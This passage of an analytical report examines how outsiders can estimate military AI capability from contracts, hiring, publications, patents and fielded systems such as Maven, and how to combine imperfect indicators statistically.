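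Some records are also incomplete. Of the 663 contracts in the first Brookings report, 159 had no dollar value and 107 had no industry code. Probasco and colleagues studied requests that are no longer online, and they do not cite individual documents because the documents are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check whether a request later led to an award.

### How to read contract data

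The records need more careful reading because of these problems, but they are still some of the best public evidence available. The following procedure narrows a list of contracts to those most likely to represent something in use.

1. Read the descriptions and remove contracts that match only because of a company's name or a passing mention of AI. Combine notices that appear to concern the same purchase.
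2. Sort the rest by the latest step they have reached. Keep tenders, awards and orders in separate totals.
3. Add up obligations and leave ceilings out of the total. Divide by the number of months covered before comparing periods.
4. Follow each large contract for several years. New orders after the first delivery are better evidence than a large first order, and renewals are better still.
5. Find out where the money comes from. A prototype usually depends on temporary research funds. If procurement or operating funds later pay for the same product, the buyer has probably decided to keep it.
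6. Record how many contracts have no price, and estimate a range for them. Do not treat missing prices as zero.

The fifth step requires some caution, because AI in wide use may still receive research money, and licences bought with general operating funds are hard to identify. In the US, a production contract that follows a successful prototype is a clearer sign, and much better evidence than a second prototype. By law, the Pentagon can award the company this contract without another competition if the prototype was completed under an other transaction that was open to competition.

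Here is how the procedure would work for two imaginary projects:

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $200 million | $15 million |
| Obligated in year 1 | $2 million | $1 million |
| Obligated in year 2 | None | $4 million |
| Obligated in year 3 | None | $5 million |
| Latest source of money | Research | Operations |

Project B is more likely to be in use than Project A, because the buyer has committed five times as much money to it, has ordered again in each of the last two years and now pays for it from operating funds. Project A would rank far above Project B on a list of the largest AI contracts because its ceiling is 13 times as high.

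The procedure has to be simpler for China, because outsiders cannot see obligations or the source of the money. The best substitutes are later notices from the same unit for maintenance, upgrades, training or more licences. For example, a contract to update the DeepSeek model at the cyber range in Anhui would be much better evidence of delivery than another tender for a cyber range, because a unit has little reason to update a system it never received.

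## Hiring and publications as indicators

Contract records reveal little about an army that writes its own software or adapts free models on computers it already owns. That army still needs skilled people, so outsiders also look for evidence of expertise, mostly by counting the specialists an armed force employs and the research papers its institutions publish.

### Where hiring data come from

Job advertisements are the easiest hiring data to collect. They usually name the employer, the location and the skills required, and a computer can search millions of them. Governments attach personnel codes to the posts and people in their own databases. These codes cover current staff, but outsiders rarely see more than totals. Professional profiles on sites such as LinkedIn show people moving between employers, although people with secret jobs often leave out the details. The PLA publishes lists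 of civilian vacancies that can show which unit is hiring and what degree subjects it accepts.

A job advertisement is evidence of a vacancy, not of a hire. In summer 2026 the Pentagon launched a campaign called War Force to recruit software engineers. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours* reports that some of the engineers would work inside individual military units. The federal personnel agency, OPM, says applicants must be eligible for a security clearance, so months may pass between the advertisement and an engineer's first day.

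Analysts also have to decide which posts count as AI work, and the War Force advertisement is a good test. The job title is "forward deployed engineer", which does not mention AI. But the skills listed include frontier AI and machine learning as well as automation and data systems, according to DefenseScoop. Whether the post counts depends on the rule:

| Rule | Is it an AI post? |
|---|---|
| The title mentions AI | No |
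| The full text mentions AI or machine learning | Yes |
| The post belongs to a chosen occupation, such as data science | Depends on the occupation the Pentagon assigns |
| The post has a code for AI duties | Depends on whether someone has coded it |

Searching only the titles of advertisements would miss the whole campaign, but searching the full text would count every engineer, even one who spends two years repairing ordinary databases. The executive order that replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" also applies to job titles, so searches of later advertisements will need new terms.

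### The AI workforce the Pentagon could not count

In December 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. Existing staff codes were little help. OPM sorts federal civilians into occupations, such as data science (code 1560) and computer science (1550), and each armed service has its own codes for uniformed personnel. Congress had told OPM to create an AI occupation or update an existing one by June 2022, but OPM found that people in many occupations did AI work and decided to issue guidance instead.

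A small survey by the Joint AI Center shows how counting AI staff by occupation can mislead. Of 93 civilians who described their own work as AI, about a quarter were operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve planning and logistics, and some were meteorologists. Computer scientists made up at most a tenth, so an analyst who counted only computer scientists would have missed the rest and included many who did no AI work. The survey was too small and informal to estimate the real proportions.

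The Pentagon decided to solve this by coding duties instead of occupations. In September 2022 it added five AI work roles, each with a three-digit code, to the framework it uses for cyber staff. A meteorologist who trains forecasting models could then have an AI code without changing occupation. But the department still had to load the codes into its staff databases, decide what qualifications each role required and update its guidance. Its AI office had not assigned these tasks to anyone or set a timetable, partly because it wanted to wait for OPM. GAO saw no reason to wait, since OPM expected to finish long before the Pentagon could.

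Meanwhile, parts of the department developed their own methods. The Air Force created six markers for enlisted personnel with AI training or experience. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency let managers search staff records for AI-related skills, and the Army Research Laboratory tracked three areas of competence that covered most of its AI staff. Adding up these results would not give a meaningful total, because someone who has taken a short course might count in one organisation but not in another.

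The Pentagon partly agreed with GAO's recommendations but argued that GAO had confused the process for work roles with the process for occupations. DefenseScoop's *GAO urges Pentagon to better define and identify its AI workforce* reports GAO's reply that the department had not explained how GAO had confused the two.

Progress since then has been slow. In August 2024 the Pentagon told GAO that it would code the AI roles by September 2026 and finish identifying the workforce by March 2027, but that it needed more money. Its AI office also aimed to code half of the "Total Force" during 2025, according to CDAO's *DoW Digital Workforce*, which lists no result. GAO's workforce recommendations were still open in May 2026, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of a later GAO review by the news site Bot Mutiny. That review, published in October 2026, suggested that Congress consider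 ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations.

A new training rule could make AI workers even harder to count. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*, reports that every cybersecurity role will now require AI training. Mark Gorak, the official in charge, put the cyber workforce at about 240,000, with a shortage of 24,000. If an analyst counts everyone with AI training, the Pentagon could soon appear to have more than 200,000 AI workers, though most would be network defenders who had taken a course.

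### Departures and new recruits

Outsiders can follow changes in particular offices even without a reliable spending total. In spring 2025, DefenseScoop's *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* described an exodus from the Pentagon's AI office. Officials spoke anonymously, but social media posts and public reports confirmed several senior departures, including that of the director of the Defense Digital Service. The office did not disclose how many people had accepted government offers to leave early. Budget documents for fiscal 2026 later showed that the office's chief technology officer was no longer a separate organisation with its own resources, DefenseScoop reported. In December 2025, the head of the AI office, Douglas Matty, left after less than a year to work on missile defence, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

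The clearest evidence that departures slowed the work concerns Advana, a data platform that had more than 72,000 users across the Pentagon by 2023. In Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025), current and former officials blame staff cuts for repeated delays to its upgrade. The article reports the loss of two leading architects and supporting staff, "nearly 60 percent of its workers". That figure probably describes the Advana team rather than the whole AI office, because the article later refers to "the loss of a few staffers". One official said the department had cut contractor staff by 80%. A person familiar with the contracts attributed the reductions to normal transitions, and the Pentagon called claims of dysfunction unfounded.

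*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the office had filled only three of the ten positions authorised for its work on responsible AI. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

Yet the office's acting deputy head, Andrew Mapes, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that moving under the Pentagon's technology chief had helped it act more quickly. On its website, the CDAO lists new projects, including Swarm Forge, which it credits with taking drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days. The office has an obvious interest in presenting the reorganisation as a success. Still, if the 90-day figure is right, an office can lose many people and deliver some projects quickly, perhaps because it has dropped others.

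War Force is unlikely to replace the staff the Pentagon has lost soon. According to Defense News' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*, the department's civilian workforce fell from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, a drop of almost 11%. About 7,600 of those who left worked in information technology. Even 900 recruits would replace fewer than one in eight of them, though a few engineers who have recently built AI might be worth more to an AI project than a much larger number of general support staff.

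### What a headcount leaves out

Advana also shows why staff totals miss much of the work. Booz Allen Hamilton had a five-year, $674 million contract to expand and maintain the platform. If half of that paid for people at $250,000 a year each, it would have supported about 270 contractors. None of them would appear in the Pentagon's count of civilian and military staff. If the Pentagon replaced them with 270 government employees, it would appear to have gained a lot of expertise, even if the same people did the same jobs.

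Headcounts also ignore differences in skill. At the technology conference that Vincent covered, Gorak said he wanted to test cyber candidates on the tasks of each job instead of relying on degrees or years of experience. The tests would have a strict time limit, and candidates could use AI. The results would measure expertise better than a headcount, but the Pentagon has little reason to publish them. Widespread use of AI tools also changes what one engineer can produce, which makes headcounts from different years harder to compare.

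Skilled staff still need data and the tools to use it, and hiring more engineers would not provide either. Getting approval to use a new data source for an AI platform can take months at the Pentagon, according to one of Defense One's sources. Bot Mutiny cites a Marine Corps respondent who told GAO that tools for checking AI systems were not available on classified networks.

The AI office's authority matters too. Until August 2025 the office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defence, who can settle disputes between the armed services. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some officials hoped the move would bring attention and restore lost staff, while a former official feared it would turn nearly finished projects into a "science project". The move could greatly affect what the office achieves without changing its headcount.

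### AI jobs advertised by the PLA

Little research has been published on the PLA's AI recruitment. CSET worked with a British company, AMPLYFI, to collect 6.8 million Chinese job postings, then searched them for AI terms such as "machine learning" and "robotics". It found that nine universities with defence ties had advertised 79 AI jobs, and that the PLA had directly advertised two. The same data contained 2,877 jobs related to surveillance.

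The count of 81 defence-related jobs may leave out AI specialists whom the PLA recruited in other ways. The PLA trains many of its own officers and can advertise civilian posts through its own channels, which a collection of commercial job sites may not cover. Most of the postings were for people with up to five years' experience, and CSET notes that experienced candidates may find jobs through personal contacts. The count also excludes jobs at defence companies, which do a lot of the PLA's technical work.

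The data are better for finding particular employers and locations. For example, 24 of the defence-related jobs were in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. Those advertisements are worth reading, but they are not evidence of preparations for a war over Taiwan, since one new university laboratory could account for all 24. An advertisement for engineers at a previously unknown unit might be more informative than the total, because it could reveal the unit's existence, location and technical needs.

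### How analysts count military AI papers

To count a military's AI papers, analysts have to identify each paper's institution and subject. In a study of AI papers from China's security forces, CSET searched authors' stated affiliations. Its search for 37 PLA-run universities included Chinese and English names, abbreviations and some former names. Where a name such as "National Defence University" could refer to an institution in another country, CSET added "China" or "PLA" to the search.

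CSET classed a paper as AI if its title, abstract or full text contained any term from a bilingual list. This rule includes papers on practical applications of AI, but it may also include a paper on ship engines that mentions a neural network once. Analysts can also train a model to identify papers relevant to AI, or group papers that cite each other and classify each group as a whole.

CSET counts a joint paper once for each organisation with at least one author on it. If a PLA university and a civilian university publish ten papers together, each is credited with ten, and adding their totals gives 20. Fractional counting avoids this double counting by crediting each university with half of each paper, so each gets five.

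The choice of language matters even more. CSET found that 93% of AI papers by China's security forces were in Chinese, so a search of English-language journals would find about one in 14. Its main source for the Chinese-language papers was CNKI, a database that has since restricted foreign access. CSET found no AI papers outside CNKI between 2010 and 2020 from the Strategic Support Force, which was then responsible for the PLA's cyber and space operations, or from the department that manages equipment development.

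Output rose across all the groups CSET studied, and rose markedly from 2017, when the government published a national AI plan. The next table shows AI's share of each group's papers in 2020.

| Group | AI share of papers |
|---|---|
| Seven Sons of National Defence | 16% |
| Universities run by the PLA | 19% |
| Strategic Support Force and equipment department (CNKI only) | 24% |
| Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police | 32% |

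The Seven Sons, civilian-run universities with close military ties, had the lowest share but published the most AI papers of any group. In 2018 they contributed to 3,781 papers in CNKI and 3,802 elsewhere. Counting all of these papers as military would repeat the dual-use mistake, because most of the universities' students are civilians and much of their research has civilian uses. The universities still belong in any study of military AI, because their researchers often work with the PLA and CSET found defence-linked research institutions among the biggest winners of the PLA's AI contracts.

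The two PLA organisations in the third row published surprisingly little, even though other analysts considered them central to the PLA's AI work. Their staff might have published under other affiliations, or their research might have been classified, but CSET could not tell which.

### Papers and citations at one PLA university

Newer counts are harder to find. Rankless' *National University of Defense Technology*, a page on an automated ranking site, lists about 35,400 papers in recent decades for the PLA's best-known technical university, including 5,500 on AI. By CSET's method, the Seven Sons averaged almost 1,100 AI papers each in 2018, a rate at which a university would reach 5,500 in about five years. Rankless' AI count seems low for decades of work at a large technical university, probably because the site covers fewer Chinese-language journals or defines AI more narrowly.

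A raw count of papers gives a minor conference paper the same weight as a major discovery. Citation-weighted counts are meant to correct this by giving more credit to papers that other researchers cite. Suppose one institute publishes 1,000 papers with an average of three citations and another publishes 250 with an average of 24. The second institute has a quarter as many papers but twice as many citations (6,000 to 3,000).

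The National University of Defense Technology has about 427,300 citations across all fields, or 12 per paper. At that rate, its 5,500 AI papers would have about 66,000. This is only a rough guess, because Rankless does not give a total for AI and citation habits vary greatly between fields. Papers on aerospace engineering (97,400) and electrical engineering (96,400) have the most citations. Papers on computer vision and pattern recognition, a branch of AI, have 55,200. The university's influence therefore seems to depend more on radar and aerospace than on AI, which a count of its AI papers would not show.

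Citations are a poor guide to military value. A paper on cleaning up recordings from one type of sonar may get hardly any citations even if the method works well at sea, because few researchers outside a navy need it. Databases also tend to record citations in English-language journals more fully, so they undercount citations of the PLA's research, which is mainly in Chinese. Citation counts are more useful for judging an institution's contribution to the science of AI than its ability to apply AI to weapons.

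### Patents

Patent applications describe inventions in more practical detail than many papers do. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, used them to show that the PLA had designed ways to process satellite images and produce intelligence reports with generative AI. Applications can also name hardware. In an investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters found that military-linked institutes described work with Nvidia's A100 chips in patents filed as recently as June 2025.

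But an inventor can patent a method without building a working product, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed. Institutions may also file weak applications to meet targets. Applications can take up to 18 months to become public, and China has a separate system of secret defence patents. Counts of public patents therefore have many of the same weaknesses as counts of papers.

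### What the papers themselves reveal

Reading a few papers can be more useful than counting thousands. RAND (2026), a US research organisation, studied more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-linked journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025, to assess the direction and difficulties of the PLA's AI work. An officer may write, for example, that a unit lacks good training data, which a publication count would not show. Writers in military journals also have reasons to exaggerate, since overstating a problem may help them get funding.

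Affiliations are particularly good evidence of collaboration, because both institutions put their names to the same work. The Center for Research Security & Integrity (CRSI, 2026) used papers published since 2019 to trace US research links with Chinese defence institutions. Strider's *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025) found joint papers between US organisations and more than 50 institutes with PLA ties. Strider sells this kind of analysis and benefits from concern about such links, but readers can check the affiliations themselves. A joint paper proves that people worked together on its subject, but it doesn't prove that the PLA used the results.

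Affiliations can also reveal new units. If several authors begin to list an unfamiliar laboratory, their earlier papers may show where it recruited its staff and what it is likely to study.

### When the number of papers falls

Publications are an early sign of home-grown military AI. Researchers may publish a method years before a company turns it into equipment, and many methods never get that far. Publications are much less informative when a unit downloads a commercial model, because it can start using the model without publishing anything. Rising counts can also mislead, because researchers have career reasons to publish more papers and, after a national AI plan, to describe existing work as AI.

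A fall in publications is harder to interpret, because governments sometimes stop scientists from publishing research that has become important. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. He was right, but the same gap could have appeared if physicists had lost interest in fission.

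Suppose a laboratory at a PLA university studies how to recognise submarines from sonar, a task for which several PLA units have sought software. It publishes 40 papers a year until 2023, then 31 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The 70% fall could mean that the laboratory lost its funding or its best researchers, or that its methods worked and the navy classified them.

Before choosing between these explanations, an analyst should check that the laboratory's output really fell. The database may have restricted access to some journals, or the laboratory may have a new name. China dissolved the Strategic Support Force in April 2024, for example, so a search for that name would show a collapse in papers even if every researcher had stayed at the same desk. If the fall is real, other evidence can help to separate decline from secrecy:

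| Evidence | More likely after a decline | More likely after classification |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' other papers | They publish on new subjects | They publish little on anything |
| The researchers' jobs | They move to other employers | They stay at the university |
| Less sensitive work at the laboratory | It falls too | It continues at a similar rate |
| Recruitment | The laboratory stops advertising | It still seeks sonar and AI specialists |
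| Purchases | Orders for data and computers stop | Orders continue, with fewer details |

None of these clues is decisive, but together they can make one explanation much more likely. Suppose the analyst initially considers decline and secrecy equally likely. Either would explain the fall, so the fall itself leaves the odds at one to one. The analyst then finds a new tender from the laboratory for sonar recordings and judges it three times as likely if the work is secret. The odds of secrecy rise to three to one, a 75% probability. If the lead researchers have also stopped publishing altogether, and that is twice as likely under secrecy, the odds rise to six to one, or about 86%.

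The ratios are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the two clues are independent. Different analysts could reasonably reach 60% or 95% from the same evidence. The 86% is only the chance that the research continued in secret, which doesn't mean the navy now has software that can find a submarine, because secret projects also fail.

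## Fielding and use as evidence of capability

Spending, chips, contracts and papers are best judged against evidence that troops use an AI system and that it works. That evidence is not very reliable, though, because most of it comes from armed forces and their suppliers, who rarely publish how they got their numbers. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for command and targeting.

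### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, and the Maven Smart System grew out of it. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study, describes the version that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed with software companies. It supports decisions rather than making them, and it covers the whole process of striking a target:

1. The system collects data from satellites and other sensors.
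2. Computer vision algorithms highlight possible targets, and analysts review them.
3. Staff discard anything that is not a valid, lawful target and rank the rest.
4. The system sends a request to strike up the chain of command.
5. If a commander approves, a firing unit receives the target.
6. Analysts record the damage in the same system.

Before Maven, staff did most of this by hand, and the people who coordinate Army firepower had no easy access to satellite images. Some of the improvement must therefore come from putting data and approvals in one place, which isn't AI. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the algorithms add.

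The platform now does much more than targeting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, listed logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgeting among its uses. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, use it.

### What the exercises showed

The 18th Airborne Corps developed its version through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first, in 2020, was a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters, according to the U.S. Department of War, and they now take place three times a year. Participants start with simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so they could quickly see whether a change had helped.

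The best-known result is Probasco's report that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Many people regard that cell as the most efficient in US military history. Taken literally, this means Maven cut the staff needed for targeting by 99%.

There are good reasons not to take the comparison with the 2003 cell literally. Probasco's team interviewed people involved in the project and watched one development exercise, but the study does not report the number of targets, the error rate or how performance was measured. The count of 20 people also excludes the engineers at the 21 or more companies that worked on the software. The 2003 cell operated in a real war, against an enemy who was trying to hide. A fairer test would give two teams the same targets, let only one use Maven, and compare their speed and mistakes.

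Results on speed have similar gaps. An officer named Cogbill told C4ISRNet that soldiers could complete a "target pass" in under a minute after several years of improvements. Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually help them make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally, each would make 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. This goal doesn't address how often the decisions would be right.

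One of Probasco's anecdotes is more convincing than the headline numbers. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. This is the model drift that GAO warned about. A force that can detect and correct this drift is likely to keep its AI working in a war, but that ability would not show up in a budget or a count of contracts.

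### Why user counts can mislead

In May 2024 the Pentagon planned to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Senior Pentagon official James Mazol said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The contract's ceiling was a useful early sign of this growth, as the Pentagon had raised it to nearly $1.3 billion in May 2025, citing growing demand.

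Mazol did not define a user, which could mean anyone with an account, anyone who has ever logged in, or someone who relies on the system every day. The distinction became more important on 1 October 2026, when the Marine Corps made accounts available to all authorised staff in a long list of units (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). To use invented numbers, if Maven had 100,000 accounts and 8,000 daily users, and the Marines added 50,000 accounts but only 2,000 of the new holders used the system daily, accounts would rise by 50% and daily use by 25%.

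User counts are even less helpful for comparing different products. More than 1.3 million Pentagon staff used the department's chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, in its first five months, according to *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms*. That is 13 times Maven's total, but the portal is unlikely to add 13 times as much to what the US military can do.

The number of older systems that a force has switched off is harder to inflate than the number of accounts it has issued. A force can issue accounts without depending on the new software, but it has to depend on that software once it retires the old. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, though he did not name them and his range is wide.

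### Venezuela and Iran

In January 2026 US forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The military used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). At the time, Claude was the only such model on the military's classified systems, where it was available through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The public does not know whether Claude helped plan the raid, only summarised documents, or did something else, and the raid's success doesn't show which because so much else contributed to it.

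According to Harper, Stanley said that Maven had helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or about 342 a day.

The figure of 13,000 targets measures the whole campaign, including the aircraft, bombs and crews. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq carried out more than 40,000 air strikes in 43 days without anything like Maven, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study commissioned by the US Air Force. Strikes and targets are not directly comparable, because several strikes can hit one target, but the 1991 campaign shows that a high rate of attack doesn't require modern AI. To work out Maven's contribution, an analyst would need to know how many targets the military would have struck without it. Maven added 1,000 targets if that number is 12,000, but 10,000 if it is 3,000.

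A target count also doesn't measure accuracy. It rises when analysts find more genuine military targets or when commanders accept weaker evidence or less important targets. An outsider cannot tell better targeting from lower standards without knowing how many strikes hit what the analysts believed was there and how many civilians those strikes killed.

Stanley also said the military was "really good" at tactical uses of AI, but acknowledged that it was not good at connecting them to logistics and procurement for a longer war. Finding targets faster helps little if munitions run out, and at the rate of the Iran campaign, 90 days of fighting would require weapons for about 30,800 targets.

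### How the Pentagon lost access to Claude

Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million, or about $100 million a year, which is around 0.01% of a trillion-dollar defence budget. The military also got Claude outside the agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, four months before the agreement, the Pentagon was using a national security version through other companies' platforms.

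In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told Fortune (2026) that a safeguard might block the software during an operation, and that the department depended on one supplier "without another alternative". The court found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

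On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Military users had about six months to replace Claude, and their difficulties in doing so are some of the best public evidence of how much they relied on it. An official told Reuters, in a story carried by Air Force Times (2026), that staff had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets. Parts of Maven needed rebuilding because developers had made them with Anthropic's coding tool. A contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

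Most of these sources were anonymous, and some had lost a tool they liked. The Pentagon's own behaviour is stronger evidence. Reuters' sources said the military was still using Claude during the conflict with Iran, after blacklisting it. An organisation that keeps using a product it has publicly called a security risk probably finds it hard to replace. The deadline for removing it also slipped from 27 August to 29 September, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) shows. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to 정's Korean news article *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

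The usual indicators would not have shown any of this. Losing such a small agreement barely changes total spending, and the number of Maven users doubled in the same months that developers had to rebuild parts of the system.

Still, the episode does not prove that the military needed Claude specifically. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. The military may have needed access to a leading model, whoever made it. Comparing Maven's performance before and after the switch would help show whether Claude mattered, but the Pentagon has not published such a comparison.

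Future access depends partly on the courts. Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic. In August 2026, a San Francisco judge struck down the action under one of them, but in September a Washington appeals court upheld the action under the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

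### Ukraine

Ukraine has fielded military AI quickly on a much smaller military budget than that of the United States. SIPRI put Ukraine's total military spending in 2024 at $64.7 billion, about 6% of the US figure, although that was equal to a third of Ukraine's GDP.

Some military AI is very cheap. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth nearly $50 million, or about $1,500 per kit. The kits help a drone stay on its target when jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. Because the Pentagon paid, the contract counts as American spending even though Ukraine gains the capability.

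In a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Bondar (2025) estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about seven drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. The hit rate is a much closer measure of capability than a user count. But these figures are estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and the rate could fall if Russian forces find better ways to hide or to shoot drones down.

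Ukraine also has data that would be hard to buy. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of battlefield video from more than 15,000 drone crews, which developers could use to train AI. Ukrainian units can earn points for hits confirmed on video and exchange them for equipment. The scheme produces unusually good evidence of hits, but units have little reason to upload misses, so analysts cannot calculate a success rate from the videos alone.

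Little of the evidence from either country is a measured result in the strict sense:

| Result | Setting | Source | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people match a cell of over 2,000 | Exercises | Probasco, mostly from interviews | No performance data |
| Target pass in under a minute | Exercises | Army officer | No error rate |
| More than 100,000 Maven users | Routine use | Pentagon official | "User" not defined |
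| 13,000 targets in 38 days | Iran | Pentagon AI chief | No estimate without Maven |
| Hit rate up from 10–20% to 70–80% | Ukraine | Bondar | No controlled trial |

The officials in the table had programmes to defend. Mazol gave his user count in the same talk where he asked Congress to fund the Pentagon's computing centres. The figures may be right, but they resemble promotional claims more than test results.

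### Why money and capability diverge

Probasco concludes that building Maven for Scarlet Dragon was "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one". Stanley similarly said that the organisations that gained most from using Maven had changed how they operated, while others had only automated what they already did.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed a general version of this argument in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that adopting a military innovation takes money and organisational change, since a force may have to alter its training, its doctrine and who gets promoted. Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a navy to reorganise around aviation, so very few navies have adopted them fully. When an innovation is cheap but disruptive, a rich, established force can fall behind a poorer one that is more willing to change. In a 2018 article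 on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which militaries had to learn to use in many ways.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli countered in a 2016 article on drone warfare that even a force with money and a flexible organisation needs engineers, factories and communications networks to use drones effectively. Ukraine's experience supports both arguments. Its units adapted quickly, as Horowitz would expect, but they also relied on foreign components and on satellite internet from an American company.

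Another problem with Horowitz's theory is that a force's willingness to change is hard to observe in advance. He suggests some signs, such as how much the force spends on experimentation and how narrowly it defines its main task. An analyst who instead infers willingness to change from successful adoption, and then uses it to explain that adoption, is arguing in a circle.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it widely through their economies, whoever invents it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States gained more from machine tools because it had many ordinary engineers who could use them. Applied to armed forces, the theory suggests that the number of competent AI users across many units matters more than a few brilliant laboratories. If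 so, counts of top papers and giant computing clusters are poor guides to military capability.

Ding was arguing against an older view, associated with George Modelski and William Thompson, that power comes from dominating the most important new industries. The Anthropic dispute gives that view some support. A handful of companies make the leading models, and if a military loses access to them, its thousands of trained users may be able to do less. Ding's evidence also comes from industrial revolutions that took decades, and a war may be over long before a slow but thorough adopter catches up.

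In Horowitz's theory, spending is a weak guide to capability because a force can buy AI and fail to reorganise around it. Ding's explanation is that a country can pay for breakthroughs that its ordinary units never learn to use.

### Combining imperfect indicators

Since no single indicator is reliable, an analyst may do better by combining several. A latent-variable model is a formal way to do this. "Latent" means hidden. The model assumes that every indicator depends on the same hidden quantity:

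indicator = constant + weight × hidden capability + error

The constant is the value the indicator would have at zero capability. The weight is how much the indicator rises for each extra unit of capability. The error covers everything else that affects the indicator, such as secrecy, relabelling and luck.

Barnum, Fariss, Markowitz and Morales (2024) used a model of this kind to build the Global Military Spending Dataset. Published sources often give different figures for a state's military spending in a given year, and many have gaps. The researchers treated each source as an imperfect measure of true spending, which they then estimated along with its uncertainty. This was easier than measuring military AI, because all their sources were meant to measure the same thing.

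Here is a small example for an imaginary force, with invented numbers. Capability is on a scale where 50 is average. The analyst already has a constant and a weight for each indicator and can turn the formula round to get an estimate of capability:

(indicator − constant) ÷ weight

| Indicator | Observed value | Constant | Weight | Estimated capability | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed AI contracts | 30 | 2 | 0.4 | 70 | 10 |
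| AI specialists, in hundreds | 30 | 5 | 0.5 | 50 | 20 |
| Accelerators, in thousands | 90 | 10 | 2 | 40 | 20 |

The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate, in points of capability. A simple average of the three estimates is 53. But renewals are more precise, so they should count for more. The standard method weights each estimate by one divided by its squared error. Renewals have half the error of the others and so get four times the weight:

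(4 × 70 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 40) ÷ 6 = 61.7

The combined estimate has a typical error of about 8, smaller than that of any single indicator. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that the force's capability is between about 46 and 78, so even with three useful indicators, the analyst cannot be sure this force is above average.

### What happens when indicators share a blind spot

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so that a mistake in one indicator tends to offset a mistake in another. That assumption is doubtful for military AI, because when a force moves its best work into secret programmes, its public contracts, job advertisements and chip purchases can all fall at the same time.

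Suppose secrecy hides 20 points of this force's capability from all three indicators. The true value is then about 82, but the estimate is still 61.7. The indicators agree with each other as closely as before, so the analyst can't detect the error from the data.

If the analyst suspects a shared error but does not know its direction, the model can include it as extra uncertainty. With a typical shared error of 15 points, the typical error of the combined estimate doubles from 8 to 17. Adding more indicators of the same kind hardly helps:

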